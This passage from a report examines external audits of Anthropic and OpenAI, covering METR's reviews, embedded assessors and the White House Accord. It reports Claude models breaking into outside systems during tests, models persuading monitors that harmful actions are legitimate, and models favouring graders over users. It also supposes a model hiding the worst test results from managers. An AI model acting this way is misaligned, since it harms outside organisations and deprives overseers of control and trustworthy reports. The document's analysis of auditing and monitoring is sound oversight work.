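4. The expected harm from severe hidden faults that appear only in certain situations is low.
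5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe caused by the faults in claims 2 and 4.

The first four claims are about the models, but the fifth is largely about the company because it depends on how Anthropic monitors its models and who responds to an alarm. A reviewer therefore needs evidence about both. Anthropic also included a review of the argument by its own AI model, Claude, but that review can hardly count as independent.

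### The October review: low risk because of limited abilities

Jurkovic and colleagues, who wrote the October review for METR, call it relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but the company's feedback led only to minor wording changes and an improvement to an experiment's method.

*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the reviewers agreed the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low on 15 July. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a higher risk.

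The reason matters because abilities change quickly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model attempts something catastrophic, a 1% chance that it is able to carry it out, and a 50% chance that the monitors miss it. If the three are independent, the overall risk is

0.10 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0005, or 0.05%.

If the next model has a 20% chance of being able to do it, the risk rises 20-fold to 1%, even though the company's safeguards are as good as before. These numbers are invented, and the real increase could be larger because a more capable model would probably also be better at avoiding the monitors.

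Anthropic had used benchmarks of covert abilities to judge whether a model could get past Anthropic's internal monitoring. The reviewers considered these benchmarks a poor substitute for testing the monitoring itself. The benchmarks did not cover tactics such as persuading a monitor that a harmful action is legitimate, which models have since used in real incidents. Some of these incidents also resembled the situation-specific faults in claim 4, which casts doubt on Anthropic's reasons for thinking such faults unlikely.

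The internal version of the report included examples of worrying behaviour and of the monitoring's response that Anthropic had left out of the public version. After reading them, the reviewers thought that the monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude, and that two of the ways a model might sabotage safety research were more dangerous. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items and have people try to get past the whole monitoring system.

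They also wanted Anthropic to consider whether AI could undermine the company's own safety decisions. For example, if managers rely on a misaligned model to summarise test results before a release meeting, it could leave out the worst results. The managers would then approve the release based on a summary from the system they were supposed to be controlling. An auditor who tested the model and reviewed the meeting's minutes separately might see nothing wrong with either.

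The way Anthropic trained its models raises a further doubt about the monitoring. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, has a section on Anthropic exposing its models' written reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". Such pressure can make the reasoning misleading, which was also the weak point in METR's spring conclusion about monitoring.

### The November review: more evidence and more redactions

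The second review covered automated research, meaning the use of AI to develop AI. The danger is that models improve faster than anyone can test or control them. METR carried out the review alongside a separate assessment of how much AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

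METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's main capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it was very unsure of that share. Because it had seen the company's computing data, it could say with confidence that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

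METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The disagreement with Anthropic seems to be over a small difference in numbers. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was therefore consistent with its best estimate, but readers could not tell how close that estimate was to two.

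| | 20 October review | 5 November review |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Automated research |
| Evidence | Internal version of the risk report | Private version of the report, internal data, about 15 interviews |
| Anthropic's rights | Veto and redaction | Redaction of non-public information |
| Redactions | None | Most of the evidence METR found most informative, in the accompanying assessment |
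| View of the risk | Low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited | Low, but the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold |

### What the difference in access explains

METR had much deeper access in November than in October, but it was equally critical both times. In each review, it accepted Anthropic's rating and disputed part of the reasoning. The reviews also covered different subjects. Benchmark scores and computing records give evidence of the pace of research, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would turn against its developer. Eleven weeks of data might therefore have been less useful to the October reviewers than to the November ones.

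METR's earlier work is a fairer comparison because it covers the same subject. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. It had access to some non-public material but did not spend a comparable period inside the company. Anthropic had relied heavily on a staff survey. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had reported the model automating research in any important field.

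In May, METR could show that Anthropic's evidence was weak, but it had to look outside the company for better evidence. By November, it could produce its own estimate from the company's data. Greater access probably explains much of the improvement, though the models and Anthropic's report had also changed.

In the autumn, METR learned that Anthropic's private estimate was close to two by reading the private report, not through access to data. The October reviewers found the worrying examples in the same way. Comparing a company's internal document with its public one takes much less time than eleven weeks of research, and it shows what the company chose to leave out.

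Anthropic redacted nothing from the review it could veto, but a great deal from the assessment based on deep access. A likely reason is that the October reviewers had fewer secrets to reveal. If so, the number of redactions is a poor measure of how well a company treats its assessors.

### Filters that did not run for eleven months

Anthropic uses filters called classifiers to block conversations in which someone seems to be seeking help with a biological weapon. It first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. Until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on conversations involving contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* counts 133 million such conversations. After discovering the gap, Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons.

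A model audit could easily have missed this, because an auditor who sent dangerous requests through the ordinary product would have found the filters working. Suppose a filter stops 99% of the dangerous requests it checks but covers only 90% of conversations. It stops about 89% of all dangerous requests (0.99 × 0.90) if they are spread evenly across conversations, but none if the people making them all use the uncovered route.

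Interviews might not have revealed the gap either, because staff who believed that the filters ran everywhere would have said so. An auditor could have compared a list of all conversations with a list of the filter's decisions to find conversations without a decision, much as financial auditors look for unrecorded sales. This organisational check is fairly simple, but its result affects how much anyone can rely on a test of the filter.

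Around the same time, SecureBio, an outside biosecurity research organisation, was reviewing the chemical and biological section of the February report. It received an unedited copy and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months, according to 春夏冬. In July SecureBio agreed with the company's ratings. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August report, and it is unclear whether SecureBio knew of it. If it didn't, the case shows that even extensive documentation can do little to help reviewers find a fault the company itself is unaware of.

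### Missed transcripts and a fourth incident

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. All three took place during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

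Anthropic had found these incidents by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

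The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others as serious. This is reassuring, though a Claude model was examining the conduct of other Claude models, and it reviewed only transcripts with obvious signs of internet access.

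Anthropic's staff, not METR, found the fourth incident, and they found it because an outsider was going to read the records. Similarly, AstraZeneca's managers began to prepare evidence once they knew that auditors were coming. The discovery also showed that Anthropic's original investigation had begun with an incomplete list of tests, so a better search of the 141,000 transcripts would not have found the incident.

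Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives both organisational and model-level causes for the incidents. It cites a failure of operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had earlier sent Congress a letter, which it later walked back, saying the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration".

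The two explanations call for different remedies. If the configuration was the whole problem, the company could fix the connection and keep using the same model. If the model was also at fault, it might do something similar wherever it found another opening. An auditor would have to examine the test environment to assess the first explanation and the model's reasoning in the transcripts to assess the second.

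### Why assessors want to be present during training

A conventional model audit begins when the developer has finished the model or is about to release it. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers, argues that meaningful external testing requires evaluators inside the company. Its plan for OpenAI, set out in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), covers training, testing and internal use.

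Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI suggests why a test of the finished model comes too late. They found that models' awareness of being tested affects their behaviour, and that models can increasingly favour what the grader appears to reward over users' instructions as training progresses. Such a model might behave perfectly in a final test because it has learned to please graders. An assessor who could examine earlier versions of the model and the rewards used in training would have a better chance of seeing how the behaviour developed.

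A model in internal use could also interfere with the company's safety research, and so affect later tests of that model and its successors. A warning issued when the model is released would not undo that interference.

Early access isn't enough on its own. Training produces a huge number of records, so someone has to choose which to read. An assessor may also find a fault that staff fix the next day, leaving outsiders unsure what the finding means for the version on sale.

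### Anthropic's terms for METR

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, a place to work, and access to tools and systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment team. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic's staff are encouraged to speak to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. Other METR employees, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on different projects, cannot see the team's work.

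Anthropic excludes a few kinds of information, such as customer data and legally privileged documents. It also normally excludes its models' architecture, because the team's members may work with competitors and because it considers architecture rarely relevant to risk. Yet METR's conclusion about monitoring in the spring pilot depended partly on knowing the models' architecture. Anthropic can approve exceptions when architecture is highly relevant, and this looks like a good case for one.

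Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest tier, Anthropic decides what evaluators see, and they need its approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may require them to remove information in agreed categories. METR, in the top tier, has similar publication rights and much deeper access. Anthropic makes the final decision on whether information falls into one of the agreed categories, but METR may say publicly whether it received the access and information it was promised.

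### OpenAI's four agreements

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Each has a narrower task than METR's at Anthropic.

| Assessor | Subject | Staff or duration | Notable condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and how safeguards work in practice | Six people; meant to be ongoing | No veto, but Anthropic decides what falls into the categories it can remove |
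| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | Needs confirmation before publishing what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study of monitoring is planned | Two assessments | First phase limited to one training run |
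| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal computations during training | A team of interpretability researchers | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. Within its chosen run, METR can sample versions of the model from different stages, read records of the model's attempts and set its own priorities.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had already spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing its monitoring, and found vulnerabilities in the system as it existed up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched the ones affecting live systems, but METR has not verified this. The planned second study could check the patches, which is the kind of follow-up that Equifax never carried out.

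Goodfire's task is the least like an audit because it gives outsiders little assurance. Goodfire analyses the computations inside models and reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers so that they can make improvements, though it will publish some of what it learns.

OpenAI's general terms cover disputes, staff discussions, cooling-off periods and delays before publication. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit research lab Transluce, gives the most detailed account of how these terms work in practice. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it goes first to a contact at the company, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. The terms that 春夏冬 describes for METR at Anthropic include no equivalent process. Anthropic decides, and METR's remedy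 is to publicise the disagreement.

### Secrecy and publication

Anthropic justifies embedded assessment partly by saying that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets. Instead, it lets outsiders see the evidence and publish "reasoned conclusions".

METR's November assessment shows the limits of this arrangement. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was holding research back. Readers would need the same information to judge whether METR's estimate was right. METR published a table describing what it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like.

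Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can assess their work. Outsiders would still have to trust METR to be honest, but they would not have to rely on its judgement on every difficult scientific question. She adds that AI companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from what they publish. This complicates Anthropic's policy, because a detailed account of how a company trains and monitors its models could help rivals make theirs both safer and more capable.

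Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may publish results only about released models. Readers of its report could learn that a public chatbot rarely deceives people, but not whether a more powerful internal model does. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which sits above management. Checking whether the committee acts on them would require an organisational audit, which none of the four agreements includes.

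Delaying publication can be reasonable. If METR found a way past OpenAI's monitoring, details published before the company had fixed the weakness could help an attacker or end up in a future model's training data. But delay also makes findings less useful. One compromise would be to announce immediately that a serious weakness exists and publish the details after it is fixed.

### Staff candour and confidentiality

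Apollo may not publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for two weeks to speed up training. Apollo could check the monitor's logs for a gap and, if it found one, publish the finding. Without access to the logs, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story.

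The rule protects the company from rumours and mistakes. Financial auditors do not rely on interviews alone either, but Apollo can check what it hears in interviews only against records that OpenAI has agreed to provide. Asking for confirmation may also reveal who spoke, especially if only three people knew about the monitor, and an employee who realises this might say nothing.

Anthropic encourages employees to talk to METR as a colleague, which should make conversations easier, but employees still have to work out whether a fact belongs to an excluded category. A cautious engineer might avoid mentioning architecture at all, even when it explains why a safeguard failed. Both companies could reduce the problem by giving assessors a confidential channel and promising in writing not to punish anyone who uses it in good faith.

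### The dispute over METR's independence

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and named METR as an example. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers that it is not.

Gyges's main objection is that METR is too close to AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of these employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that METR's free use of companies' models is worth a lot of money. METR also received $10 million of its recent funding from a RAND programme financed by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects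 that the money was always intended for METR but admits having no proof.

The objection about power is easier to verify. Bank supervisors have legal authority and a bank cannot ask them to leave, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could end the arrangement. Events after Gyges's article support the objection. Midway through the November assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR could disclose the decision but could not overrule it. METR also noted that criticising redactions might affect its future access.

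Gyges also doubts that METR has enough staff, since METR has told the press that it employs about 35 people. The six at Anthropic would be 17% of them, and METR has also agreed to work at OpenAI. Anthropic has thousands of employees. A small team can still investigate a few questions well, as METR did with the pace of research, but it cannot monitor a whole company.

Anthropic's October terms partly address this, because the team works under an enforceable contract and Anthropic cannot veto what it publishes. The company says it admits evaluators voluntarily, thinks every frontier developer should do the same, and wants several evaluators to have top-tier access. It defines an independent evaluator as one that holds no shares in the company and does not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the first condition but, on a strict reading, may not meet the second, because it cannot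 do this work without Anthropic's cooperation.

METR has published sharp criticism of Anthropic's methods, which counts against the suggestion that its staff go easy on their friends. But it has also accepted Anthropic's rating in all three reviews described here. This could be because the risk was low or because METR is too ready to agree. METR's reasons are public, so readers can assess them except where Anthropic has removed the evidence.

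Conflicts of interest can also arise during the work. One member of METR's November team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had an unconflicted colleague check that person's work. A cooling-off period, which bars people from moving between assessor and company for a set time, would be a stronger safeguard. OpenAI's terms include cooling-off periods, while 春夏冬's account of Anthropic's mentions none. But few people have the necessary skills, and some might refuse to become assessors if a cooling-off period stopped them taking a better-paid job afterwards.

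Other assessors also have financial ties. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thinks the refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's motives, but that its assignment still looks like contract work. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for assessments. Anthropic says that pooled funds or governments should pay in the long run, but that neither source exists yet. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends.

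### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors and the subjects they will study, especially since the company invited them voluntarily. But he argues that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and did not mention Altman's pledge, which Mowshowitz reads as a sign that the company is retreating from that pledge. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

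The assessors largely agree about the facts. Transluce says its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". It calls the pilot a first step and says that it and OpenAI intend to carry out a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, though they have not settled the details. OpenAI calls the programme a first phase.

Starting small can be reasonable. A company that gives outsiders broad access before it has secure arrangements could leak its weights or its users' data. An assessor with a narrow question may also learn more in six weeks than one who is free to examine the whole company. But a narrow scope brings back the problem of sampling. METR's first assessment will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so it would not cover a fault in a smaller run.

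EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that by early December Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the four-month pilot. Researchers at another group, Nightingale, said Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding on whether models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect it.

Apollo could make this complaint publicly because it had negotiated "meta-transparency", its term for the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce has a similar right and plans to list what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how each refusal affected its conclusions. For example, if OpenAI refuses a request for the results of a particular deception test, readers will know that the test exists and that Transluce did not see the results.

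## The White House Accord and the hiring of external auditors

OpenAI presented its embedded assessments as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed this voluntary agreement on 29 September 2026. Each company promised to run safety controls on its models and to have its staff, an outside auditor and its board check them. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year, a month before they are due to have minimum standards for the controls.

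The accord's name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The agreement covers the companies' existing models as well as future ones. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, links the accord's wording on hacking to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond their test environments.

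### Four layers of controls and audits

The Accord has one page of text and one page of signatures. The table follows the detailed account in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The last column is an interpretation.

| Who acts | What they do | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who run the controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; make sure models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Model and system |
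| An internal team | Checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that someone fixes any problems | System and organisation |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | System, and possibly the model |
| An independent committee of the board | Receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors; makes sure someone fixes the problems | Organisation |

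The company's own staff are the only people the Accord clearly requires to examine the models. This internal team resembles the internal audit function that Gomez and colleagues proposed, but the Accord does not require the team to be independent of the engineers who built the controls.

The Accord is strongest on follow-up. Equifax learned from an audit that it was failing to patch its software, but nobody checked whether it had improved. Under the Accord, both the internal team and the board committee must make sure problems are fixed. The committee also hears from the staff who run the controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before its agent hacked Hugging Face. Reporting directly to the board might have helped, provided that managers did not edit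 the reports first.

Under the four layers, no outsider has to review the decision to release a model. Even if the controls correctly identified a dangerous ability, managers could release the model, and the external auditor could still report that the controls had worked.

### Does the auditor check documents, controls or models?

Suppose a developer has a monitor that should raise an alarm whenever an agent tries to reach the internet from a test environment. An auditor could read the design documents and confirm that the monitor is installed and that someone is responsible for it. Or the auditor could stage harmless attempts to reach the internet, count the alarms and see how staff respond. A more ambitious auditor would also test the agent to find out whether it would try to escape and how.

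The Accord requires an assessment of whether controls are "operating as intended", so reading documents is not enough. The auditor could meet this requirement by planting attempts for the monitor to catch, using a simple program that imitates an agent instead of the model itself. If the monitor caught all of 59 independent attempts, the auditor could be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of attempts of that kind, because a monitor that catches exactly 95% would have only a 4.8% chance of catching all 59 (0.95 to the power 59). But a capable agent might find a method that the program does not imitate.

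Checking some controls requires testing the model. One promised control is monitoring models' capabilities, which a company does largely by testing them. To learn whether those tests work, an auditor would have to repeat some of them, perhaps with better prompts or more computing time. A less thorough auditor could just check that staff ran the tests and filed the results. Both could claim to have assessed the control, but only the auditor who repeated the tests might discover that they underestimate what the model can do.

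The words "as intended" also let the company set the standard. If a developer designs its monitor to check one in ten of an agent's actions, and it does so, the monitor is operating as intended even though it leaves the other 90% unchecked. The auditor would need an outside standard, or permission to criticise the design, to call this a failure.

The White House's later wording adds to the uncertainty. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company agreed to set up its own team and hire an outside auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor who monitored the models would become one of the company's controls and could not independently assess whether the monitoring works. A table of the commitments in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, assigns the monitoring to the internal team,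 which fits the Accord better.

Trump seems doubtful about outside inspection of models. Duball quotes him telling reporters that it is "very hard" to let somebody into them because they are so complex. Yet outsiders have examined models' written reasoning at four companies, and Goodfire is studying the internals of OpenAI's models. The complexity is a reason to choose auditors with the right skills and give them enough access, but the Accord doesn't mention either.

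### One word that could separate the two levels

The Accord lets a company choose an "auditor or evaluator", so a developer could meet the commitment by hiring either an accounting firm to examine its procedures or a technical group to test its monitoring. Anthropic has engaged METR, SecureBio and Accenture, which have different skills, and in October it was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. But the Accord would let another signatory hire only one firm, for a narrow task.

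The December statement may also have narrowed the choice by using only the words "auditor" and "hire". Some assessors, including METR and Transluce, take no fees from the developers they examine. It would be perverse to exclude them because they are unpaid. Anthropic and OpenAI have both linked their existing arrangements to the Accord, but the White House has not said publicly whether those arrangements are enough.

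### What the Accord leaves undefined

Eleven days before the signing, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted every frontier developer to admit evaluators to examine its models, its serious incidents, and its training, deployment and oversight practices. Such an examination is much closer to a combined audit than the Accord's question about controls. The letter also specified several terms that the Accord leaves open.

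| Issue | Accord and December statement | Open letter |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for passing | None yet; companies will meet regularly to develop standards | Not its subject |
| Independence | The auditor must be "independent", without a definition | No ownership or control by developers, no other significant business with them, no payment that depends on findings |
| Qualifications | None | Deep technical expertise, with several organisations covering different risks |
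| Access | Not specified | Evaluators disclose what access they had |
| Publication | Reports go to the board committee; no duty to publish | Evaluators control their reports and are open about methods and findings |
| Completion | No date | Not its subject |
| Penalties | None | Not its subject |

The Accord's most important omission may be that it doesn't require audit reports to be published. The companies say the audits will give the public confidence in their technology, but a report that only the board reads can't do that. AstraZeneca's audit had the same limitation. METR will publish its assessments of Anthropic under its agreement with the company, not because of the Accord.

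The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the Accord sets no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and safety advocates replied that this does not make it enforceable. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that he suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort. The administration then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The task force can press the companies for dates, as it did in December, but the commitments remain voluntary.

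### An auditor in December, standards in January

The Accord had no deadlines until members of the task force met the companies on 3 December. Stan lists five commitments from the statement the White House issued that evening.

| What each company will do | Due |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
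| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

A company that had done nothing by 3 December has four weeks to choose an auditor and agree a contract. The contract would normally settle the scope, fee and access, but the company may not yet have decided which controls it will have or how well they must work. Suppose it signs for a ten-week review of the monitor on its public chatbot, then in January adopts a standard that also covers agents in training. The auditor then lacks the access and time it needs, and has to ask the client for a bigger contract.

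The auditor might also help write the standard and later have to judge controls against its own rules. There is also a risk that the company writes the standard alone and sets it at whatever level its controls already reach. "Minimum internal standards" could also mean six different standards. One company might require its monitor to catch 90% of planted attacks within an hour, and another 60% within a day. Both could pass their audits, and customers told only that they had passed would not know that one monitor was much weaker.

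Auditors can assess a control's design on a single day, but the control must operate for a period before they can tell whether staff use it consistently. In SOC 2 security audits, a "Type 1" report covers design on one date and a "Type 2" report covers operation over a period, often six months or more. If a control begins on 31 January, a six-month record will not exist until the end of July. Under the audit risk formula, an auditor who cannot yet rely on the controls has to do more direct testing. Here that would mean testing the models, which the Accord does not explicitly permit the auditor to do.

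The board committees are unlikely to have much audit evidence when they meet. AstraZeneca's relatively light audit took 14 weeks, and an audit of that length that began on 31 December would end in early April. A committee that met in January could confirm that the company had hired an auditor and adopted standards, but probably not that the controls worked. The companies also say only that they "will aim" to hold the meeting.

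Hiring auditors before the standards exist can still make sense. An auditor who arrives early can learn how the systems work, list the models that the controls should cover, and test existing controls against developers' published safety policies. The contract could cover a design review first and tests of operation later, with a right to extend the scope once the standards exist. An early baseline would also make it harder for a company to lower its standards to fit its results.

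### Auditors want rules for auditors

Avani Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) welcomes the Accord but objects that it does not specify who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment through assessments of very different quality. Desai is particularly concerned about firms that helped design the controls they assess, and about narrow assessments that customers mistake for approval of the whole system.

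Desai also argues that an assessment needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine governance and evidence. Neither group is automatically qualified to do the other's work. Desai cites as progress a joint offering from the American accountants' institute AICPA and the company AIUC, which pairs a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical testing of AI agents. The Accord permits this kind of combination but does not require it. The offering is designed for companies selling agents, and a certificate for an agent would not cover a frontier developer's unreleased models.

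In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a second auditor argues that rules would protect not only the public but also careful auditors, who could otherwise be undercut by careless ones. The economic reasoning seems right. If a thorough audit costs $1 million and a superficial one $100,000, and both satisfy the Accord, a company with no other reason to pay more will choose the cheaper one.

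Both critics earn their living from this kind of work, and stricter rules could bring their profession more business. Accreditation might also favour established assurance firms over small research groups such as METR, which have more experience of testing frontier models. But the AI Evaluator Forum called for similar independence rules in its letter, and many of the signatories are researchers, so the argument does not depend on the interests of accreditation firms. Desai's disclosure proposals would be easy to adopt, since auditors can state in their reports who did the work, what they examined and what they left out without waiting for a new accreditation scheme.

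### The case for starting before the rules are ready

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the Accord as a start that "the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). His defence has some merit. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter refers to public calls for embedded evaluators by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft. Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord even though their heads are not among those named. Microsoft did not sign, although its chief executive is named in the letter.

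Legislation could also take a long time. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Duball describes Congress as at an impasse, and quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson saying that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" an earlier set of legislative ideas. Detailed audit standards could go out of date just as quickly. Lawmakers could learn from a few rounds of audits which kinds of access matter and which questions auditors can answer. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

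This argument depends on people outside the companies being able to learn from the first audits, because lawmakers will have little to build on if the reports stay with the boards. A voluntary scheme also has the least effect on the companies that most need it. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues in Duball's article that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race between developers. Liability may already give the companies a reason to commission serious audits, since OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack. But it could also discourage them from publishing the results, as it seems to have done with hiring audits in New York.

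### Three bills in Congress and two state laws

By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in Transformer. None is law yet, but all three would go much further than the Accord by creating a regulator in the Commerce Department, setting up evaluations and letting the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ in how much weight they place on the company and how much on the model.

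| Proposal | Examination of the model | Examination of the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Government evaluations, with power to block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards for an assessor to apply |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | Secondary to the decision about each model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluations, with power to block a dangerous model | Government evaluators work inside the company |

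The MONITOR Act's main checkpoint is the release of a model, so it could miss harm from models that a company uses only internally, unless the regulator also looked at those. Evaluators inside a company, as under the SAFE AI Act, could more easily connect a test result with the decisions behind it. They would also have the government's authority, which METR lacks at Anthropic. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, and developers could release several generations of models in that time.

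None of the three would override stronger state laws. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they use outside assessors and how involved those assessors were in evaluating a new model, but it does not require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law closely, also requires developers to describe their use of outside assessors but does not require them to hire any.
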